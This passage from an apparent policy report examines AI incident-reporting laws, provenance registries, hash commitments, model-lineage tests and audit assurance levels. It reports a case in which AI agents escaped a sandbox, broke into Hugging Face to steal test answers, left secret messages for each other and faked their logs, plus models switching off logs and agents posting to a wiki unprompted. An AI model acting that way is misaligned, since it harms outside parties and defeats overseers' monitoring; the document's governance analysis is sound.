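The two American laws are weaker still on outside evaluation. They require a developer to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The EU Code commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched properly and found nobody suitable. California may soon go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations, which are not yet law, for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading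 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Deadlines, recipients and redactions

California's 15 days start when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that puts off deciding whether an event qualifies can argue that the period has not begun. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) closes most of this gap by also starting the state's 72 hours when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An auditor can test this by reading emails and logs to see what staff knew and when. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

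The first report can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to. The EU Code calls for a first report on each incident by the deadline, updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer has to cover the chain of events and the root cause, which an auditor needs to judge whether the company could have prevented the incident.

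Both states exempt these incident reports from public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. There are so few large developers that readers will probably guess some of the names, but they won't be able to see which company reported nothing.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California a developer can specify a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it. New York's office may share these summaries with other government bodies. California's sharing clause covers incident reports and employees' complaints but not the summaries, and within the state's agency, only staff with a specific need to know can read them. Neither law gives outside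 auditors a right to read the summaries. A drafter who wants auditors to find omissions should add that right, because a confidential filing is useful for checking what the company told everyone else.

In both states, developers may redact published documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But neither law requires anyone to compare the two versions. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the framework and the report on each model unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, so it can compare them with the published versions.

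### How the Hugging Face breach slipped past the definition

These rules about timing and content depend on what counts as an incident, and a case in July 2026 tested the definition. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safety filters turned off. The agents ran on the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

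Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, as KQED reported. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the law had required OpenAI to report anything. California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of four things:

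1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
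4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm to people or property, so a thief could copy a frontier model without triggering a report if nobody got hurt. This limit was deliberate. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The Act's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition, which includes theft of weights that leads to a loss of property.

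That leaves the fourth category, which requires a developer to report only if every part of it is met. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach had arguably happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside yet knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. METR later investigated and found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes deception much easier to argue. The hardest part to establish is still that the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because it injured nobody and cost relatively little.

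Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) are less cautious, writing in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting. Politico reported the same, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No court is publicly known to have ruled on the question. The uncertainty is a fault in the drafting, because a company has to settle several contested questions about deception and catastrophe before it knows whether it must report, and reporting is meant to help answer such questions.

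Arnold and Llerena would still treat deception and loss of control as sufficient grounds for a report, but would no longer require them. They want reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or expose a failure of safety or security, even if nobody has been harmed and the model is still unreleased. A drafter could make part of this a factual question by asking whether a model has gained access to a computer system that nobody authorised it to use. An engineer can answer that within hours, and for the Hugging Face breach the answer is yes.

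The EU Code might have applied to the breach. It requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of becoming aware of them. It is less clear whether this duty covers an unreleased model, because the AI Act regulates models on the European market.

No definition of an incident would cover everything an auditor wants to know. The models of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood switched off their logs on a simulated network, in an evaluation designed to see whether they would. SB 53 rightly excludes behavior elicited by such evaluations from its fourth category of incident, because developers shouldn't have to file an emergency report whenever a safety test reveals a problem. Failed tests need a separate, more routine reporting duty with a longer deadline.

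### OpenAI's voluntary alternative

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposed amendment would cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description, but the amendment would not cover a model that deceived only its own developer.

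The next case showed how narrow this wording was. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode doesn't fit neatly into any of the EU Code's categories either, because it caused no security incident or measurable harm. It was still evidence that the agents were doing things nobody had asked for. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

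The company published its proposal in mid-September, after identifying six new incidents. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that developers would report misalignment incidents publicly and involve third-party auditors in the more complex cases. Public reporting is an advantage over the state laws, and a voluntary scheme can cover odd events like the wiki without waiting for a legislature to define them. Henry Papadatos, head of the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but "only based on their goodwill".

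Papadatos's objection matters most when a company has something to conceal. Under a voluntary scheme, the company can stop reporting when the news gets bad, and outsiders will see only that it has published no incidents lately. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, so the scheme in effect penalises candour. The proposal would be more useful as a first draft of a legal duty, since it at least shows what one large developer considers feasible.

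### New York City's missing bias audits

New York City has tried a public disclosure duty on a much narrower subject. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Before using such a tool, the employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias and must publish a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

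Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants about the tools.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the other 95% were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a report is not evidence of either compliance or violation.

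The city's enforcement didn't resolve the doubt. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department in charge had relied on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they are badly placed to complain. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent three quarters of them to the wrong place. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

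The simplest repair would have been for the city to require every large employer to file a one-line declaration saying whether it used a tool and, if it considered the tool exempt, why. Tax authorities do this with nil returns, which a business files even when it owes nothing. An employer that filed nothing would then clearly be in breach, a false declaration would be a definite act by a named person, and an inspector could check a sample.

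New York State has taken a step in this direction. New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to register with a state office called DIGIT, disclose their major owners and renew the filing every two years. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, and it has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Outsiders will therefore know which companies have accepted that the law covers them. They still won't know whether a registered company that reports no incidents had none, because the RAISE Act doesn't require companies to file a report stating that they had no incidents.

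### Why uniform, dated reports expose concealment

The California Legislature declares in SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but the law prescribes no format for safety reports. A developer may put the required summaries in a larger document and arrange them as it likes. If a test is missing, readers can't easily tell whether the developer ran it.

In the example with five developers, that uncertainty let the developer that scored 40 stay silent and have buyers rate it at about 51. Suppose each developer has to tick "not run", "run and published" or "run and withheld" on a standard form. Buyers know that a developer that ticks "run and withheld" scored 20 or 40, so they assume 30. The developer that scored 40 then does better by publishing, which leaves only the developer that scored 20. The form restores the unravelling without forcing any developer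 to publish its score, provided they all tick the right box.

Dates help an investigator with the harder question of whether companies agreed to keep quiet. Suppose developers must also state on the form, which they file confidentially with a regulator, when they decided to withhold a result. All four developers ran the log test in February, their heads of safety attended the industry workshop on 6 March, and the safety reports came out between April and June.

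| Developer | Report published | Decision to omit, if each decided alone | Decision to omit, if they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6 April | 30 March | 9 March |
| Birch | 20 April | 13 April | 9 March |
| Cedar | 4 May | 20 March | 10 March |
| Dogwood | 1 June | 11 May | 10 March |

If each company decided alone, the decision dates are scattered, and Dogwood decides only after seeing the other three reports. If they agreed, all four decisions fall within days of the workshop, about four weeks before Alder published the first report that Dogwood could have imitated. Dates clustered this way give an auditor a reason to read the messages from 6 to 10 March, though they don't prove an agreement, since new guidance from a regulator that week could also produce the cluster. Companies may lie about the dates, but they would have to do so consistently and in writing, and their own emails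 can contradict them.

If uniform reports are public and detailed, members of a pact can use them to check that nobody has broken it, and cartels depend on that kind of policing. This is less of a problem where the law requires an answer, because the members would have to agree to file false ones, which is much riskier than agreeing to leave something out. For optional items, it is safer to send the detail to the regulator and publish less of it.

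### Cost, security and box-ticking

The best argument against broad mandates starts from how little anyone knows. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. On this view, a detailed form is likely to lag behind current dangers, and companies will fill it in without thinking about them.

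New York's regulator can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information gathered after an incident (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53, so larger changes there have to go through the legislature. Flexible rules are less predictable for developers, and a weak regulator may never use its powers, as Local Law 144 suggests. Still, a list of tests is easier to keep useful if an agency can revise it each year than if it is written into a statute.

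Cost is a weaker objection for companies with revenues above $500 million, though engineers can't fix a problem while they are writing a report about it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company dealing with an incident could send a simple notice at once and a full account after containing it. For less urgent matters they favour periodic reports, which also reduce the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. The volume of reports is a burden on the government too. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) treat the extent to which a risk has materialised as a separate design choice. A drafter can use it to decide how much to require, from a few lines for a near miss to a full investigation when somebody has been hurt.

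The security objection is stronger. A collection of reports describing how models escaped their sandboxes would be valuable to an attacker, and a state emergency office is not an obvious place to keep it. Sharing copies increases the risk, but a report that only one agency can see does little good. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Developers could also leave the technical details needed to reproduce an attack out of the filing and show them to inspectors on their own premises.

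A badly written duty can also reduce what there is to disclose. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Its framework must describe how it approaches such risks, but a vague framework may not commit it to much. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies in this position have a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously, and propose minimum requirements for the assessment itself. They would also let companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that no company is penalised for assessing its risks thoroughly. That may encourage honesty about near misses, but it would prevent a regulator from noticing that one developer, or four, had stopped reporting a test. To avoid this, the regulator can keep the names and remove them only from what it publishes.

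## Building a public registry of models and training data

A report that a model failed a safety test is of limited use if readers can't tell which version failed, what the developer built it from, or whether it is the version on sale. A provenance registry supplies this information by publicly listing the developer, parent models and training data for every version of each model.

Registry entries refer to one another, so a developer that hides something in one entry risks contradicting another. Suppose version 5.0 of a model failed a test, and the developer trains it further to make version 5.2 and marks the same test "not run". Anyone can compare the two entries and see that the later one has no result for a test the earlier version failed. If four companies stop reporting results for that test in the same spring, an auditor can compare the dates of their entries.

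The labels that some companies attach to AI-made images provide a different kind of provenance. Signed metadata or an invisible watermark can identify the tool that produced a picture, which helps viewers judge whether the picture is real. The label does not describe the tool's training data or the tests it failed, and a correctly labelled picture can come from an unregistered model.

### One entry, field by field

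An entry for the model that Birch released in April might look like this:

| Field | Public | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Birch, and the executive who certifies the entry | Nothing |
| Version | Birch 5.2, entry number 417, hash of the weights | The weights |
| Parent model | Birch 5.0; no other model's output used in training | Training logs that support this |
| Data sources | Name, version, size and collection dates of each dataset; names of Birch's web crawlers | List of every document in training order; contracts and prices |
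| Computing used | Between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations | Exact figure and a log of each training run |
| Tests run | Log test: run and withheld | Results, prompts and test conditions |
| Incidents | Number reported to regulators, including zero | The reports |
| Date | Filed 19 April; every later change dated | When Birch decided to withhold a result, and who decided |

The registry issues each model's entry number before training begins and never reuses it. If Birch abandons a model or keeps it for its own staff, the number remains in the registry without a released model, and an auditor can ask what happened to it. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they began to refuse clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients, because companies had been publishing their successful trials and withholding the others. A developer could still train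 a model without requesting a number, and an auditor would need the developer's computing records to find out.

Birch can keep the sealed files itself instead of storing them on a government server, and give the registry only a hash of each one. A thief who broke into the registry would then get nothing of value, and an auditor could still check that Birch had not altered the files.

### Sealing a record with a hash

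A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. A standard function called SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and even a one-character edit to the file produces a completely different string. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to create a second file with the same hash.

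Suppose Birch's model switched off the log in 23 of 200 test runs. Birch can commit itself to this result without revealing it:

1. In February Birch saves the result in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the hash of the file and sends only the hash to the registry, which publishes it with the date.
3. In October an auditor asks Birch for the file, including the random number, and calculates the hash again.
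4. If the two hashes match, this is the file that Birch had in February. If somebody has changed 23 to 3 in the meantime, they don't match.

Without the random number, a competitor that knew the file's format could work out the result by hashing all 201 possibilities, from 0 to 200, and seeing which one matched.

The same procedure works for the weights. An auditor can confirm that it received the file Birch registered, but it needs other checks to establish that customers are using that model.

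For training data, Birch can hash each document, then hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the registry stores only the last hash. Birch can later prove that a document is in a list of two million by revealing that document and 21 hashes, without showing the rest of the list. That would be useful to writers and artists. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that copyright owners need a yes-or-no answer about their own work much more than a general statement that the data includes copyrighted material.

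A hash proves that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true or complete when it was filed. If Birch had typed 3 instead of 23 in February, the hashes would still match in October. Birch could also leave a dataset off the list before hashing it. Or it could file one hash for a bad result and another for an invented good one, and later reveal only the record behind the second. The registry can prevent this double filing by accepting only one hash per test and version, and keeping any corrections next to the original.

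The rules should also treat a developer that can't produce a file it committed to as having broken them. Otherwise, developers could hide files by claiming to have lost them. Privacy law complicates this, because a person may have a right to have their data deleted. With a Merkle tree, the developer can delete that person's document and keep its hash, so an auditor can still check everything else.

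### What governments already collect

No government publishes a registry with all these fields, but several collect parts of one.

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission calls its form for this summary a "common minimal baseline" in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form's three parts cover the provider and model, the data sources, and how the provider processed the data, including how it removed illegal content. The sources include public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries and must state and justify any gaps, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

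A company that modifies someone else's model only has to cite the base model and describe the data it added, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This works well if the base model has its own summary of training data, but if it doesn't, readers can't use the citation to find out what the base model was trained on.

California's AB 2013 has required similar summaries since January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether the developer licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it by suing under its general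 unfair competition law.

The EU's AI Act also provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers enter the system's purpose and whether it is still on the market, and only authorities can read the entries on policing and migration. As adopted in 2024, the Act made providers register even systems they had judged not to be high-risk after all. New York City's law on hiring software had no such requirement.

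China has required companies to file recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion since 2022, and it extended the requirement to generative AI services in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the filings it has accepted, but not the safety assessments that companies submit.

| Scheme | Each entry covers | What the public can read | One central list |
|---|---|---|---|
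| EU training-data summaries | A model or family of models | The whole summary | No |
| AB 2013 | A generative AI system or service | The whole summary | No |
| EU high-risk database | An application | Most entries, with a basic description of data | Yes |
| China's filing lists | An algorithm or service | Name, company and filing number | Yes |

The United States has no national registry of frontier models, though the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed one in 2023. Later that year an executive order by President Biden required developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The list that New York is compiling under the RAISE Act will name developers rather than models.

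### How fully developers have complied

The EU summaries are the only part of this that outsiders have checked thoroughly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the Commission's form into 242 questions, weighted them by importance, and graded each summary from A to F for transparency and usefulness. In January 2026 they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from other developers. Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Where the form asks about public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

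Developers published many more summaries around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. Most of the large developers got a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness, while the small French company Pleias got an A+ for both. The 46 models include GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face. The related model GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary, and OpenAI may not need to publish another if Sol derives from Luna.

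The low grades reflect gaps that would frustrate any auditor. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes most developers for admitting to using Common Crawl, a large and regularly updated copy of the web, without saying which version. None of them named the specific websites they crawled, although the form asks for this. Google covered whole families of models with one document, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters. The summaries were very hard to find, and the researchers came across some by accident. A central list would make them easy to find at almost no cost.

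A summary can get a good grade without being true, because the graders could compare it with the Commission's form but not with the training data. A good grade is also easier to get when there is little to disclose, which is partly why Bria, an image company that says it trains only on licensed data, did well.

Compliance in California looks no better. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures under AB 2013 address the required topics but name no specific datasets. Shen and colleagues think this vagueness may be rational, because a violation of the unfair competition law carries a penalty of up to $2,500, while an honest list of sources could invite a copyright suit. They also point out that nobody can verify such general statements by querying the finished model.

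### Testing for undeclared parents

The parent field is easier to check from outside. A developer may leave it blank to avoid a licence fee, or because the parent has a known flaw. But an adapted model usually keeps some of its parent's traits, and statistical tests can detect them.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. The test gives both models the same random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and counts how often they continue in the same way. It then compares the suspect model with several unrelated ones. If Dogwood's model agreed with Alder's on 60% of the prompts and with no unrelated model on more than 40%, that would be evidence that Dogwood's model was derived from Alder's. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the links that the test reported were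 real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones.

A model can have several ancestors, and Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, try to find all of them. They took 455 models from Hugging Face whose developers had declared a parent or were themselves listed as one. For each test they hid the true ancestors of a model among unrelated candidates. The method works in rounds:

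1. Measure how far each candidate's answers are from the target model's.
2. Shuffle these distances among the candidates 1,000 times, to see how close the closest one would be by chance.
3. If the closest candidate is closer than chance can explain, move it to the list of ancestors and start again with the rest.
4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 candidates. The method therefore missed an ancestor 4% of the time, within the 5% limit the researchers had set.

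These results are impressive, but they come from easy cases. The largest model in either study had about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Nikolić and colleagues also did not study deliberate evasion, which a developer that lies in a registry is likely to try.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, leaves fainter traces. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some small models on a larger model's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. Their test identified every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but they tried it with only one teacher model.

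Even a test that catches every distilled model and wrongly flags only 2% of the others could not settle a case alone. Suppose a registry used it on 1,000 models whose developers all deny distillation, and 20 of those denials are false. The test would flag those 20 models and about 20 of the other 980, so about half of the flagged models would belong to honest developers.

The tests may also be less accurate on new models than advertised. One method compares how many tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) different services count for the same prompt. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that it worked perfectly in development, but on new models it could be applied to only half the cases, and it recognised half of the related pairs among those. *Watermark Basins* (2026), which detects distillation through watermarks in the teacher's output, did measure its false accusation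 rate on models held back from development, and it matched the nominal rate. A registry should use such tests to decide whose training logs to read, and base its verdict on the logs.

The strongest evidence requires the order of the parent model's training data, which only its developer has. Models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, and developers normally shuffle their data. If a suspect model predicts the documents that Alder used late slightly better than those it used early, it probably descends from Alder's model, because nothing else would connect it with a random order. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tried this on more than 40 adapted models. In all but six cases, the odds of so strong a pattern arising by chance were at most about one in 100 million. This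 is why Birch's sealed entry includes the training order. To let outsiders repeat the test, Birch could reveal the order of just its Wikipedia articles.

### Two accounts of the same dataset

Entries can also expose each other. Suppose Birch and Cedar both buy Quarry, a collection of two million recorded work sessions by system administrators, and register it as follows:

| | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
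| Dataset | Quarry, release 3 | Quarry, release 3 |
| Sessions used | 2,000,000 | 1,998,860 |
| Overlap with registered tests | None | 1,140 sessions, removed |

The difference matters because the 1,140 sessions closely resemble the log test. A model trained on them may have learned what the testers want to see, in which case Birch's 23 failures in 200 runs make the model look safer than it is.

An auditor with access to both companies first has to check that the supplier sent both the same files. Each company added its own random number before hashing, so the public hashes would differ even for identical files. The auditor therefore opens both commitments and compares the files with the supplier's copy. If all three copies match and Birch's list of training documents includes the 1,140 sessions, Birch's entry is wrong.

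Birch may still not have lied. Its engineers may have searched for the exact wording of the test, while Cedar's searched for the same task worded differently. Shen and colleagues warn that there is no settled definition of what it means for a text to be "in" the training data, and that models can reproduce passages they have never seen word for word. The registry should therefore require developers to state how they searched. But if Birch's sealed records include a search from January that found the 1,140 sessions, the executive who certified "None" in April will find that answer hard to defend.

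If Birch and Cedar had agreed to keep quiet, both would have entered "None" and the public would have noticed nothing. The agreement would then work only if the supplier and every other customer also kept quiet. A third developer that bought Quarry and described it honestly would contradict both entries, even without knowing about the pact.

### Secrets, attackers and bad entries

Developers object most strongly to naming their data. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, its training data law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company argues that even a partial list would tell rivals what to collect. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI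 Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Popular AI reports that one judge asked where the state's power to demand information would end.

xAI's worry isn't silly, since a rival really could learn something from a list of datasets. But the information loses commercial value as models age, and it remains useful to auditors. A registry could keep the names of licensed datasets sealed for a year or two and then publish them, and auditors could read them from the start.

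Attackers could use the registry too. If they know which websites a developer crawls, they can plant text there for the next model to learn from. The parent field lets both attackers and defenders who find a flaw in a base model identify every descendant that may share it. Defenders' need for this information justifies publishing the parent field, but the full list of crawled sites can stay sealed for a while.

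False entries are a bigger danger, because people will trust an official registry. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning: random samples in 1994 showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agencies later stopped random checks. Penalties can also distort what companies report. After sesame became an allergen that producers had to declare, more of them listed it as an ingredient, since they risked little by over-reporting. A developer could likewise list thousands of datasets to be safe, making the important one hard to find.

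Some false entries will be honest mistakes. Kuditipudi and colleagues found by accident that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, an open model made for research and widely used by researchers, had almost certainly been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation. A registry therefore needs a simple way to correct entries, and the penalties should be much lower for errors that developers correct themselves than for errors that auditors find.

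A disclosure published in two places can also become inconsistent. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) checked all 522 data brokers in a California registry and could not verify whether the figures they had filed matched those on their own websites. A model registry can avoid this problem by publishing each entry on its own site and having developers link to it.

Entries also go out of date quickly. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker lists 11 models from OpenAI alone, and developers often change a model without changing its name. AB 2013 requires a new summary only after an update, such as retraining or fine-tuning, that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, but any change to the weights produces a different hash. The registry could ask developers every three months to confirm that the registered hash still matches the model on sale, and mark the entry as lapsed if they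 don't.

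## Choosing an audit's scope and level of assurance

A registry can confirm that the model Birch sells is the version Birch tested, but not whether Birch's engineers use a riskier model that nobody watches or whether its managers ignore bad results. An auditor who wants to find out has to decide beforehand which parts of the company to examine, how deeply and for how long, and a developer with something to hide will pay close attention to those decisions.

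### How a sound test can mislead

An auditor can test a model competently, report the result accurately and still leave readers with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: treating a part of the company, or a simplified version of it, as if it were the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

The simplest option is to examine only the flagship model. Birch may also have previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and research models with wider permissions than anything it sells. Birch 5.2 could pass every test while nobody examines a research model that can reach the company's servers. Testing only the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testers who see only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging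 Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

Configuration drift occurs when the auditor tests one setup and the company then changes it. If Birch gives version 5.2 a web browser in May, loosens a filter or rewrites the model's standing instructions, the result of April's test may no longer hold. The registered hash would still match, because it covers only the weights.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a request to write attack code but help with every step when a program splits the job into ten harmless-looking requests. Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk behind strong controls.

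The fourth error is to check security at the wrong boundary. A company may protect its public product with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but leave the servers that store the model's weights poorly defended. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without those safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

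A developer can exploit all four errors without lying, by offering its best-behaved product for audit and letting readers assume that the result covers the rest. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and governance. Knowing who wrote a document, and under what incentives, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it. An auditor could learn from an earlier draft that a manager cut a paragraph from Alder's safety report, which no test of the model could reveal.

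An auditor who tries to cover a whole company in six weeks will cover it thinly. It is often better to examine one claim thoroughly and list the products, teams and computing clusters left out. Auditors who suspect coordinated opacity also need to match their scopes across companies. If the auditors of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each choose different tests and months, they may never discover that all four companies dropped the log test in the same week. Using one auditor for all four would solve this, but it would give the developers reason to worry that their secrets will leak to each other.

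### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how much work supports a conclusion. Each level keeps the access of the one below and adds more. At the lowest level, auditors reach the model mainly through an API, which lets outside programs send it prompts.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
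|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API; its written reasoning; a few internal documents; signed statements from the company | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews about governance | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside key systems; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking that the audited models are the ones in use; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 |
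| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as managers make them; searches for undisclosed training | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; facilities at short notice; full access for several independent teams | Hardware that proves what it is running; surprise inspections; attacks on the audit's own checks; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

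For detecting concealment, the important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because auditors below AAL-3 mostly catch errors. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or a glaring gap between a policy and the paperwork. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not deceiving anyone, and so can miss a long-running effort to conceal something.

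Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to catch deliberate deception, and in January Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was feasible yet. An AAL-3 auditor has to assume the monitoring equipment works as intended, and could miss very sophisticated deception or collusion among several parties. AAL-4's standard comes from arms control, where inspectors expect the other side to cheat whenever it can.

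An auditor at a lower level may still expose a lie. If Alder kept the earlier draft of its report, an AAL-2 auditor who reads the release records could well find it. But if that auditor finds nothing, readers learn very little about whether Alder is hiding something.

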